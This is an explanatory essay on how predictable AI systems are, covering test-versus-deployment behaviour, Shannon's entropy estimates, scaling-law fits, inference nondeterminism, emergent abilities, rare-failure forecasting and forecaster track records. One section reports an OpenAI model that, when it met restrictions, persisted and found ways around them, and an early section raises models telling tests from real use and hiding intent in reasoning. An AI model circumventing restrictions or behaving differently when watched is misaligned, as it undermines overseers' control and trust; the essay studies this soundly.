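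A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it. But if it can always tell tests from real use, then being in real use is like blood pressure in the medical example, with one value in every test and the other in every real task. The share of records with the new value is zero, so the calculation used for the second drug can't rule anything out.

### Evidence from inside the agent

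In principle, an observer could decide between the two medical models without a trial by examining the agent's internals. The observer would have to find out what the agent expects for patients on the second drug and show that this expectation determines its choice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that interpretability research, which studies how AI models work inside, has so far had limited success in reducing uncertainty about their behaviour. The paper points out that an automatic fitting process produces current models, so developers have no blueprint that explains what each part does.

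Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is easier to read than their internal calculations. In one test, Williams and colleagues predicted rates of misaligned behaviour with an average error of a factor of 2.5 when the grading model could read this reasoning, and 3.1 when it couldn't. The difference was too uncertain to show that reading the reasoning helped. Williams and colleagues also warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide what they intend.

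An observer could ask the agent what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues leave this out of their analysis because it isn't obvious that a system's answers match its actions. The experiment by Zhou and Ackerman gives some support to this doubt, since the outcomes that models said they preferred had no detectable effect on their work.

Knowing the medical facts can also help the observer, as long as the agent knows them too. If both knew that patients at level 1 differed from the others only in a recorded characteristic, such as age, the observer could work out what the agent expects for patients on the drug by looking at patients of the same age who were already at level 1.

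### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a real case in which testing missed a behavior that later use revealed. The case involved an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying and looked for ways around it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

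OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, which its staff noticed during limited, monitored use inside the company. In some cases every step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to follow its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can interrupt it, and then restored limited access.

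Unlike in the medical example, the agent changed as well as the setting. The earlier behaviour that the post describes came from models that gave up sooner, and OpenAI suggests that tests meant for shorter tasks may miss what a more persistent model does.

OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is plausible, and the theorem about unspecified changes also suggests it. But the post doesn't support calling this gap unforeseeable. In one of its main examples, the model took about an hour to find a way past its restrictions during an internal evaluation, so a test could bring out this kind of behaviour without lasting for days. OpenAI had also designed the model to be persistent, and it says that tests are most useful when their tasks match those in real use in kind and length.

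Longer tests with restrictions in place could probably have shown in advance that the model would try to get around them, though the exact steps it took may have been impossible to predict. This is easier to say afterwards, when everyone knows which obstacle to test. The post doesn't give the earlier tests' results, so outsiders can't judge whether they contained warning signs.

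## The next word from a language model

A language model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. People easily confuse how well a model can predict text that people have written with how well anyone can predict what the model will write. When a model predicts a person's text, the missing information is in the writer's head, whereas everything that determines the model's own output is inside a computer.

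### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated the entropy of English by having a person guess it one character at a time:

1. He chose a passage that the subject had not seen, using only the 26 letters and the space.
2. The subject guessed the first character, and kept guessing until she got it right.
3. Shannon wrote down the number of guesses, and the subject moved on to the next character with all the earlier ones in front of her.

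In one passage of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

To estimate entropy from guesses, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses. The twin could reconstruct the passage from only the number of guesses the subject needed for each character. If the number is 3, for example, the twin's third guess is the right character. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text, so the text can't have more entropy than they do. Most of the numbers are 1, so their entropy is low.

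This gives only an upper limit, because the same share of correct guesses can come from different amounts of uncertainty. In a language with two letters, for example, the best guess might be right 80% of the time. If the odds are 80–20 for every letter, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If the next letter is certain 60% of the time and a coin toss otherwise, the best guess is still right 80% of the time, but the entropy is only 0.40 bits per letter. Shannon's formulas for the upper and lower limits give these two values.

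For English, he took 100 short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and ran a further test with about 100 earlier characters known.

| Earlier characters known | Lower limit, bits per character | Upper limit, bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| About 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits per character. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English has roughly one bit per letter, and thought the figure might be lower for a reader who had seen whole chapters.

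Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, doubt the statistical validity of Shannon's figures because he used only one subject, so they repeated the experiment with many people online. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, changed the method instead. Their subjects bet on the next character at odds of 27 for 1, and the bets show both what they expect and how sure they are. Someone who always bets half her money on the right character multiplies her money by 13.5 each time, which corresponds to an entropy of one bit per character.

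### Estimates from language models

A language model gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. This makes its log loss on real text easy to calculate. No forecaster's expected loss can be below the conditional entropy, so the model's average loss over enough text gives an upper limit on that entropy.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average loss of 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.77 bits per character for human prose, using a statistical method that needs no language model. That method estimates its probabilities from the same text it measures, so its result may be too low.

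These figures also depend on how much earlier text the predictor can see. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four models on Shannon's game, using web pages, Wikipedia articles, news, stories and poems. With 100 characters of earlier text, the models' losses on web pages were within Shannon's limits. But the losses kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, so even that far into a document, a model predicts slightly better if it can see the beginning.

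Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at about 100 characters. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a steady decline towards zero, in which case the next character would be almost certain given enough preceding text. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline than Hilberg's curve implies, but they can't rule out that it ends at zero. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and the losses on them did seem to level off. It isn't clear whether this is due to the poems themselves or to the amount of poetry in the models' training data.

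Three of the four models were also about as uncertain as they should have been. With long contexts, the average entropy of their forecasts matched their actual loss. That would happen if they had reached the limit, but Scheibner and colleagues note that it could happen for other reasons. For example, the forecaster in the first section who said 50% for everybody passed the same test.

### The constant in scaling laws

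Another way to estimate the limit is to train models of many sizes and extrapolate the trend in their losses. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data or computing power. Developers use scaling laws to plan training, though a lower loss may not bring a particular ability.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

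loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third as D grows, so with unlimited size and data, only E would remain. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E should correspond to the "entropy of natural text", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it that way. On this reading, E is the conditional entropy and the other two terms are the divergence.

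In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula. They didn't have the original results, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
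| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fits predict similar losses, 1.92 and 1.97 nats per token. The fits differ more in the share of that loss that a larger model and more data could remove, which is at most 12% in the first fit and 8% in the second.

The two estimates of E, the irreducible loss, differ by 0.12, about four times the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for theirs. The difference arose because the original fitting program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop searching for the best constants too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed the mistake.

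Both teams used the same formula and largely the same runs, so their disagreement shows only that the fitting matters. E also depends on at least three other choices:

- **The formula.** Kaplan and colleagues used one in 2020 that has no constant term. Under that formula, the loss falls to zero with unlimited size and data, whatever the training runs look like.
- **The text.** Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on program code from GitHub, 0.67 on web pages and 1.11 on a collection of maths exercises. (A byte is one character of plain English.) Some of the loss on the exercises is a computation limit, because their answers follow from the questions.
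- **The context.** Hoffmann and colleagues derived their formula for a model that sees up to a fixed number of earlier tokens. Since losses keep falling as the context gets longer, a longer limit would probably give a lower constant.

Even with all of these settled, the data may not determine the constants well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the standard way to four sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. They then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run, the extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computing a given loss would take. Part of this spread came from the standard method missing the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score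 still differed by a factor of 75. E describes a model of unlimited size, so estimating it requires extrapolating further than any of these forecasts.

This matters less for planning. The main advice from 2022 was to increase model size and data in equal proportion, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice still holds. But E is weak evidence about the entropy of English, because if every model in a study shares a weakness that neither a larger size nor more data fixes, the fit counts the resulting loss as part of E.

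### How a model picks a word

Text written by GPT-5 has 0.74 bits of information per character by the statistical method described above, nearly the same as human prose, so a reader would find the two about equally hard to predict. However, a developer can rerun the model, which nobody can do with a human author.

A model usually chooses its words by *sampling*:

1. The model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested has 100,278 tokens to choose from.
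2. The program adjusts these probabilities according to its settings. A low "temperature" makes likely tokens even likelier, and a high one evens out the odds.
3. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains the number.
4. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

Suppose the text so far is "The sky was", and the model gives "blue" a probability of 60%, "grey" 30% and "clear" 10%. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Numbers up to 0.6 mean "blue", numbers from 0.6 to 0.9 mean "grey", and the rest mean "clear". If the program draws 0.73, the next word is "grey".

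How well someone can predict this depends on what she has.

| What the predictor has | Best forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the model's earlier writing | Rough odds | More than 1.30 bits |
| The model's weights (its parameters) and settings | 60%, 30% and 10% | 1.30 bits |
| The weights, the settings and the random number | "grey" | 0 |

An outsider who can ask the same question many times can get close to the second row by counting the answers, but she can't get any further without the random number. Programs usually calculate their random numbers from a seed, so anyone who has the seed as well as the weights and settings can in principle reproduce the whole text, which puts them in the position of Shannon's identical twin.

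Without the seed, uncertainty builds up over a long answer. Suppose the model chooses between two words at each step, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A reader who always guesses the more likely word is right 90% of the time. But the chance of guessing ten words in a row correctly is 35%, and for 100 words it is about 1 in 38,000. Each word adds 0.47 bits of entropy, so 100 words have 47 bits, the same as 47 fair coin tosses.

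Most of that uncertainty may be about wording. If someone asks a good model for the capital of France, an outsider can be almost sure that the answer will contain "Paris" but can't predict the rest of the sentence.

### Different answers with sampling switched off

At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token and uses no random numbers, so the same question should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the cause to rounding.

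Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

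The operations a language model needs to produce text don't normally depend on which part of a graphics chip finishes first. A common explanation for the varying answers is that the chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, but according to Thinking Machines, this isn't the cause. The company ran the same large calculation, of a kind that models rely on, 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results were identical down to the last digit.

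Other people's requests change the order of the additions. A server processes requests in groups to save time, and the size of each group depends on how busy the server is. When there are many requests, each of the chip's cores can compute a whole sum. When there are few, that would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, and the result may differ in its last digits.

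A tiny change in the computed probabilities usually makes no difference to the text. But if the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can swap their order, and every later token depends on the one the program picked. The same can happen with sampling, when the random number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens.

Thinking Machines measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights are public. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

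Someone who knew all 80 texts in advance and always predicted the most common one would have been right 7.8% of the time. Going by these counts, the uncertainty over the whole text was between 3.7 and 6.3 bits, which is still small for a text of that length. A text of 1,000 words with 90–10 odds at each step would have 469 bits.

### Making the order of the sums fixed

Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the affected operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, however many requests the server is handling. The hardest to rewrite was attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Programs normally split this calculation into more or fewer pieces depending on how much of the chip is free. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always divides 1,000 values, for example, into three pieces of 256 and one of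 232. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

Fixing the order made the software slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests for answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, so these times don't show how much a fixed order has to slow the software down.

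The 80 versions would have looked random to someone sending questions to the server. Seeing more of the model's answers would have improved her odds of predicting the next one, but she couldn't have been certain without knowing how many other people were using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines changed the system so that the answer no longer depended on that number, rather than making the number available. A branch-free sort similarly removes the need for the processor to predict the results of comparisons.

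Even with the fix, a different chip or software version may round differently, so a copy is reliable only if it runs on a matching system. An outsider who uses a company's model over the internet usually has neither the weights nor the seed, so the fix doesn't help her predict the wording of a sampled answer, even if the company could reproduce it exactly.

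## Forecasting a new model's abilities and rare failures

A developer about to train a large language model can forecast its average loss closely, but often can't say whether it will be able to do a particular task. The developer can test the finished model, but tests cover only a tiny share of the requests it will receive after release. Developers can recover some of the missing information, mostly from probabilities that ordinary test scores don't show. People who forecast AI progress in general have a different problem, in that most of them have been wrong in the same direction.

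### Why the average is easier to forecast

A scaling law describes loss averaged over a large amount of text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues, calls it paradoxical that developers can predict this average but not a model's specific abilities.

Averaging accounts for much of the difference. Suppose adding long numbers matters for one token in 100,000. If a model suddenly learns to do it, its loss on those tokens might fall by 5 bits, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00005 bits, too little to notice. A model that learns many thousands of such skills at different times can have a smooth loss curve even though it learned each one suddenly.

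The steps are visible when there are only a few skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to calculate 16 binary digits, each from three of the 16 digits it received. The total loss stayed level for long stretches, then dropped sharply when the network learned another digit.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly the same average loss can differ substantially in how well they do tasks. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would therefore leave some uncertainty about how well a model will do them.

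### Sudden abilities and harsh scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability may come from how researchers score answers, for example by giving no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

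If a problem needs ten correct steps and mistakes at different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems (0.8^10). At 95% per step, it solves about 60%.

| Probability of getting each step right | Log loss per step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.1% |
| 65% | 0.62 bits | 1.3% |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 11% |
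| 90% | 0.15 bits | 35% |
| 95% | 0.07 bits | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 90% |

A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right solves about one in a thousand ten-step problems. On a test of 100 such problems, it will score zero about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model that can't do any of the steps. As models improve from there, their scores barely change at first and then rise quickly.

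If this explanation is right, success rates should be easier to forecast on a logarithmic scale. The chance of getting all ten steps right is the chance of getting one right raised to the tenth power, so its logarithm is ten times the logarithm for one step. If the loss per step changes smoothly, so does the logarithm of the success rate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports such a pattern on real benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed.

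Harsh scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer's own finding that, of the test sets with marked breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, 8% remained emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, also concludes that smoother scoring removes only some of the jumps.

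Some jumps also come from a change in how people use the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models suddenly becoming much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. A forecaster who looked only at model size would have missed this improvement, because it depended on the prompt.

### How often a task follows the trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to see how often performance follows a regular trend. On 18 of them (39%), performance was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the model's loss. On the other 28, performance got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, improved suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend at all.

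The trend could also depend on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a task of answering questions about a passage, which collection looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on program code.

Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and a second group had both used. Performance on three of them followed visibly different trends in the two studies. On a common-sense test, for instance, it went up and down in one study and improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices.

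On another test, BoolQ, the second group's results showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. Gadre's models covered a wider range of losses and did show a trend, so the unpredictability on BoolQ came from the design of the second group's study. Lourie and colleagues say their results apply to current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. Their result is also compatible with the power law for log accuracy, since a formula that works for one fixed training recipe may not work for another.

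Later work has reduced the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, because averaging those losses would hide the differences between them. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

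When small models score near zero on a test, their results are hard to extrapolate to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gets around this by giving the models varying amounts of help. Models that fail without help do steadily better as they receive more of it. The method fits one formula to the effects of both help and scale, then uses it to calculate how a larger model would do without help. In one demonstration, the largest model was trained with 5,600 times as much computing power as any model used to make the forecast. A formula fitted only to the small models' unaided scores overshot.

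So a small model that scores zero may still contain information about what larger ones will do, but the test is too hard to reveal it.

### The same training with a different seed

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds to see how much the seed matters.

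Zhao and colleagues trained models of different sizes, using 200 seeds for each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. At many of the larger sizes, some models did well, some did badly, and few were in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump. In a similar counting task, performance jumped sharply with size for one seed and followed almost a straight line for another.

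The results still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by their loss on the hardest digit of each answer instead of counting correct answers, so harsh scoring did not cause the split.

They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. Training such models from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they randomized the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and trained it further. They did this with 80 random seeds. A tenth of the training text came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question. One group of the resulting models scored close to 0% on MMLU, while the rest scored 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the first group had failed to learn how to give an answer in the right format. Every model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format. The gap in scores is therefore weaker evidence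 of a difference in knowledge than it appears, but it shows that two copies of the same model can end up with very different results, even though the training losses of the 80 models formed a single smooth group.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule about word order, but the two rules give different answers on longer test sentences. Models with six layers did better on those sentences on average than models with three, but each one's score was harder to predict. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%, while the three-layer models mostly scored around 70%.

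A developer who trains one very large model gets one draw from a distribution like this. She knows the seed, the data and the program, which together determine the result apart from small differences in rounding. But nobody knows how to work out the result from them without doing the training, so the limit on predicting it is mostly one of computation, as with the middle column of Rule 30.

### Signs that appear during training

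The developer may still get a warning before training ends. Baherwani and colleagues tracked abilities in Pythia, a set of public models saved at 154 points during training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The models that learned it did so abruptly, at points that varied from seed to seed.

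Each time, the ability appeared together with new patterns in the model's attention to earlier tokens. To repeat a sequence, the model must find where the current number occurred before and copy the number that came next. Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of 16 components from a model that had just learned the task into the version saved just before. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could, so it had been missing those attention patterns.

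*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses one such pattern as an early sign. In 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, part of the network learned to look at the previous token before the model learned to continue repeated sequences. The models reached the two stages in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match). The first stage typically came 975 training steps before the second, about 15% of the whole run.

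The sign can give false alarms. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the sign appeared in all ten models that could not develop the ability. A stricter combination of signs gave no false alarms. This preprint covers only small models, and only abilities whose workings researchers already understand, so they cannot use the method to anticipate an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

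### What a clean test allows

After training, developers test a model for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. These tests, including simulations like OpenAI's, can miss very rare failures. Simple arithmetic shows how common the missed failures could be.

Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate were 0.03%, the chance of this would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that 100 million uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

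The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this rule to several models and notes that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper reports results for three definitions, the strictest of which counts only harmful answers.

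If the developer knew the failure rate was exactly 0.03% and failures were independent, she could forecast 30,000 failures in 100 million uses, give or take about 350. She still couldn't say which conversations would fail, because that depends on what users type and on random numbers the program hasn't drawn yet.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test that records only whether the model failed throws away information. The model gives a probability to every possible token, so a developer can often calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was, even if it never appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger number of queries:

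1. They collect test queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
3. They take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to how the highest one grows with the number of queries.
4. They extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

The curve assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds. The developer has measured the values in the first two rows, and the rest are forecasts.

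| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Someone who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures and learn nothing about the later rows. The reason to expect a regular curve is extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

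They tested the method on requests for instructions for 10 chemical and 9 biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. When they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came that close 86% of the time. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest was off by a factor of about 250.

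These tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In a smaller test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku would give any useful instructions, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. That assumption fails if attackers learn from their attempts or people start using the model for something new. Each curve is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast. The largest deployments in their experiments had at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while companies' models handle billions of queries a day. The method also requires someone to name the behaviour in advance.

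### Failures too rare to sample

Other methods can find rare failures more efficiently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, spend more of their samples on answers that have begun in a worrying way. Suppose a failure requires three unlikely turns in an answer, each with a chance of 1%. It happens once in a million answers, so ordinary sampling would need millions of them. But out of 1,000 answers, about ten will take the first turn. Continuing each of these beginnings 100 times gives another 1,000 answers, about ten of which will take the second turn, and the same step can be repeated for the third. After 3,000 answers, many of which share their beginnings, the developer can multiply the three rates to get an estimate of one in a million. In practice she has to recognise which beginnings are promising, and Liu and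 colleagues use the model's internal activity to do this.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a version of the model that the researchers deliberately made unsafe, then corrects for how much more often that version misbehaves. In many cases, a "safe" model's harmful answers were rare in testing but common enough to occur in wide use. The method requires access to the model's weights. The researchers could check it against ordinary sampling only on prompts where the model failed often enough for them to count the failures, so the check doesn't cover the rarest ones.

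*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques that physicists and chemists developed for rare events in molecules. All of these methods give more information per unit of computing than counting failures does, but forecasting failures in real use also requires queries that resemble the ones people will send.

### The record of AI forecasters

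In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI and other subjects. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI.

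| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Later forecasts from another Forecasting Research Institute panel were also too low. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while earlier models had together solved three.

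In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task, measured in human working time, the best model would be able to complete 80% of the time. The research group METR tracks this measure. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

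Not all forecasts of AI progress were too low. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some background in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
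| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

AI 2027, an especially aggressive scenario, described faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found that progress on its numerical measures was at about 65% of the pace it had described. They later raised this figure to 75%.

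### Errors that fall on one side

A forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction can reduce her error without learning anything new about AI. Suppose her forecasts for four benchmarks were too low by 8, 10, 12 and 14 points, for an average squared error of 126. Adding 11 points to each forecast would have cut the errors to 3, 1, 1 and 3 points and the average squared error to 5. If her earlier misses were similar, she had the information to make that correction in advance, so most of her error was reducible. Jones and colleagues check their own method for this kind of bias and find that it gave too low a probability in only 34% of cases. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so they take this as a sign that theirs needs improvement.

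The record of AI forecasts fits this description fairly well. The institute published its findings about the first tournament's misses in September 2025, but the programming forecast made that winter was still far too low. Across the whole tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends, which suggests that they made poor use of facts they had. However, that comparison covers all 38 questions, and the rule did well partly because many of them were about things that change slowly.

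In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) identifies two mistakes in his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 40% by the end of 2025. His first mistake was to set many forecasts halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster trend since. His second was to think of a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although it represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20% on the curve that benchmarks tend to follow early on. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes.

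Telling forecasters to expect more progress in general would not have helped on every subject. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The correction has to come from the record on each subject, and it may stop working when the trend changes.

### The case for wide uncertainty

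Benchmark results are not independent, which weakens the argument from one-sided errors. If a new training method improves models at mathematics, programming and computer use, a forecaster who didn't foresee it will guess too low on every test, and ten such errors should count as only one because they share a cause.

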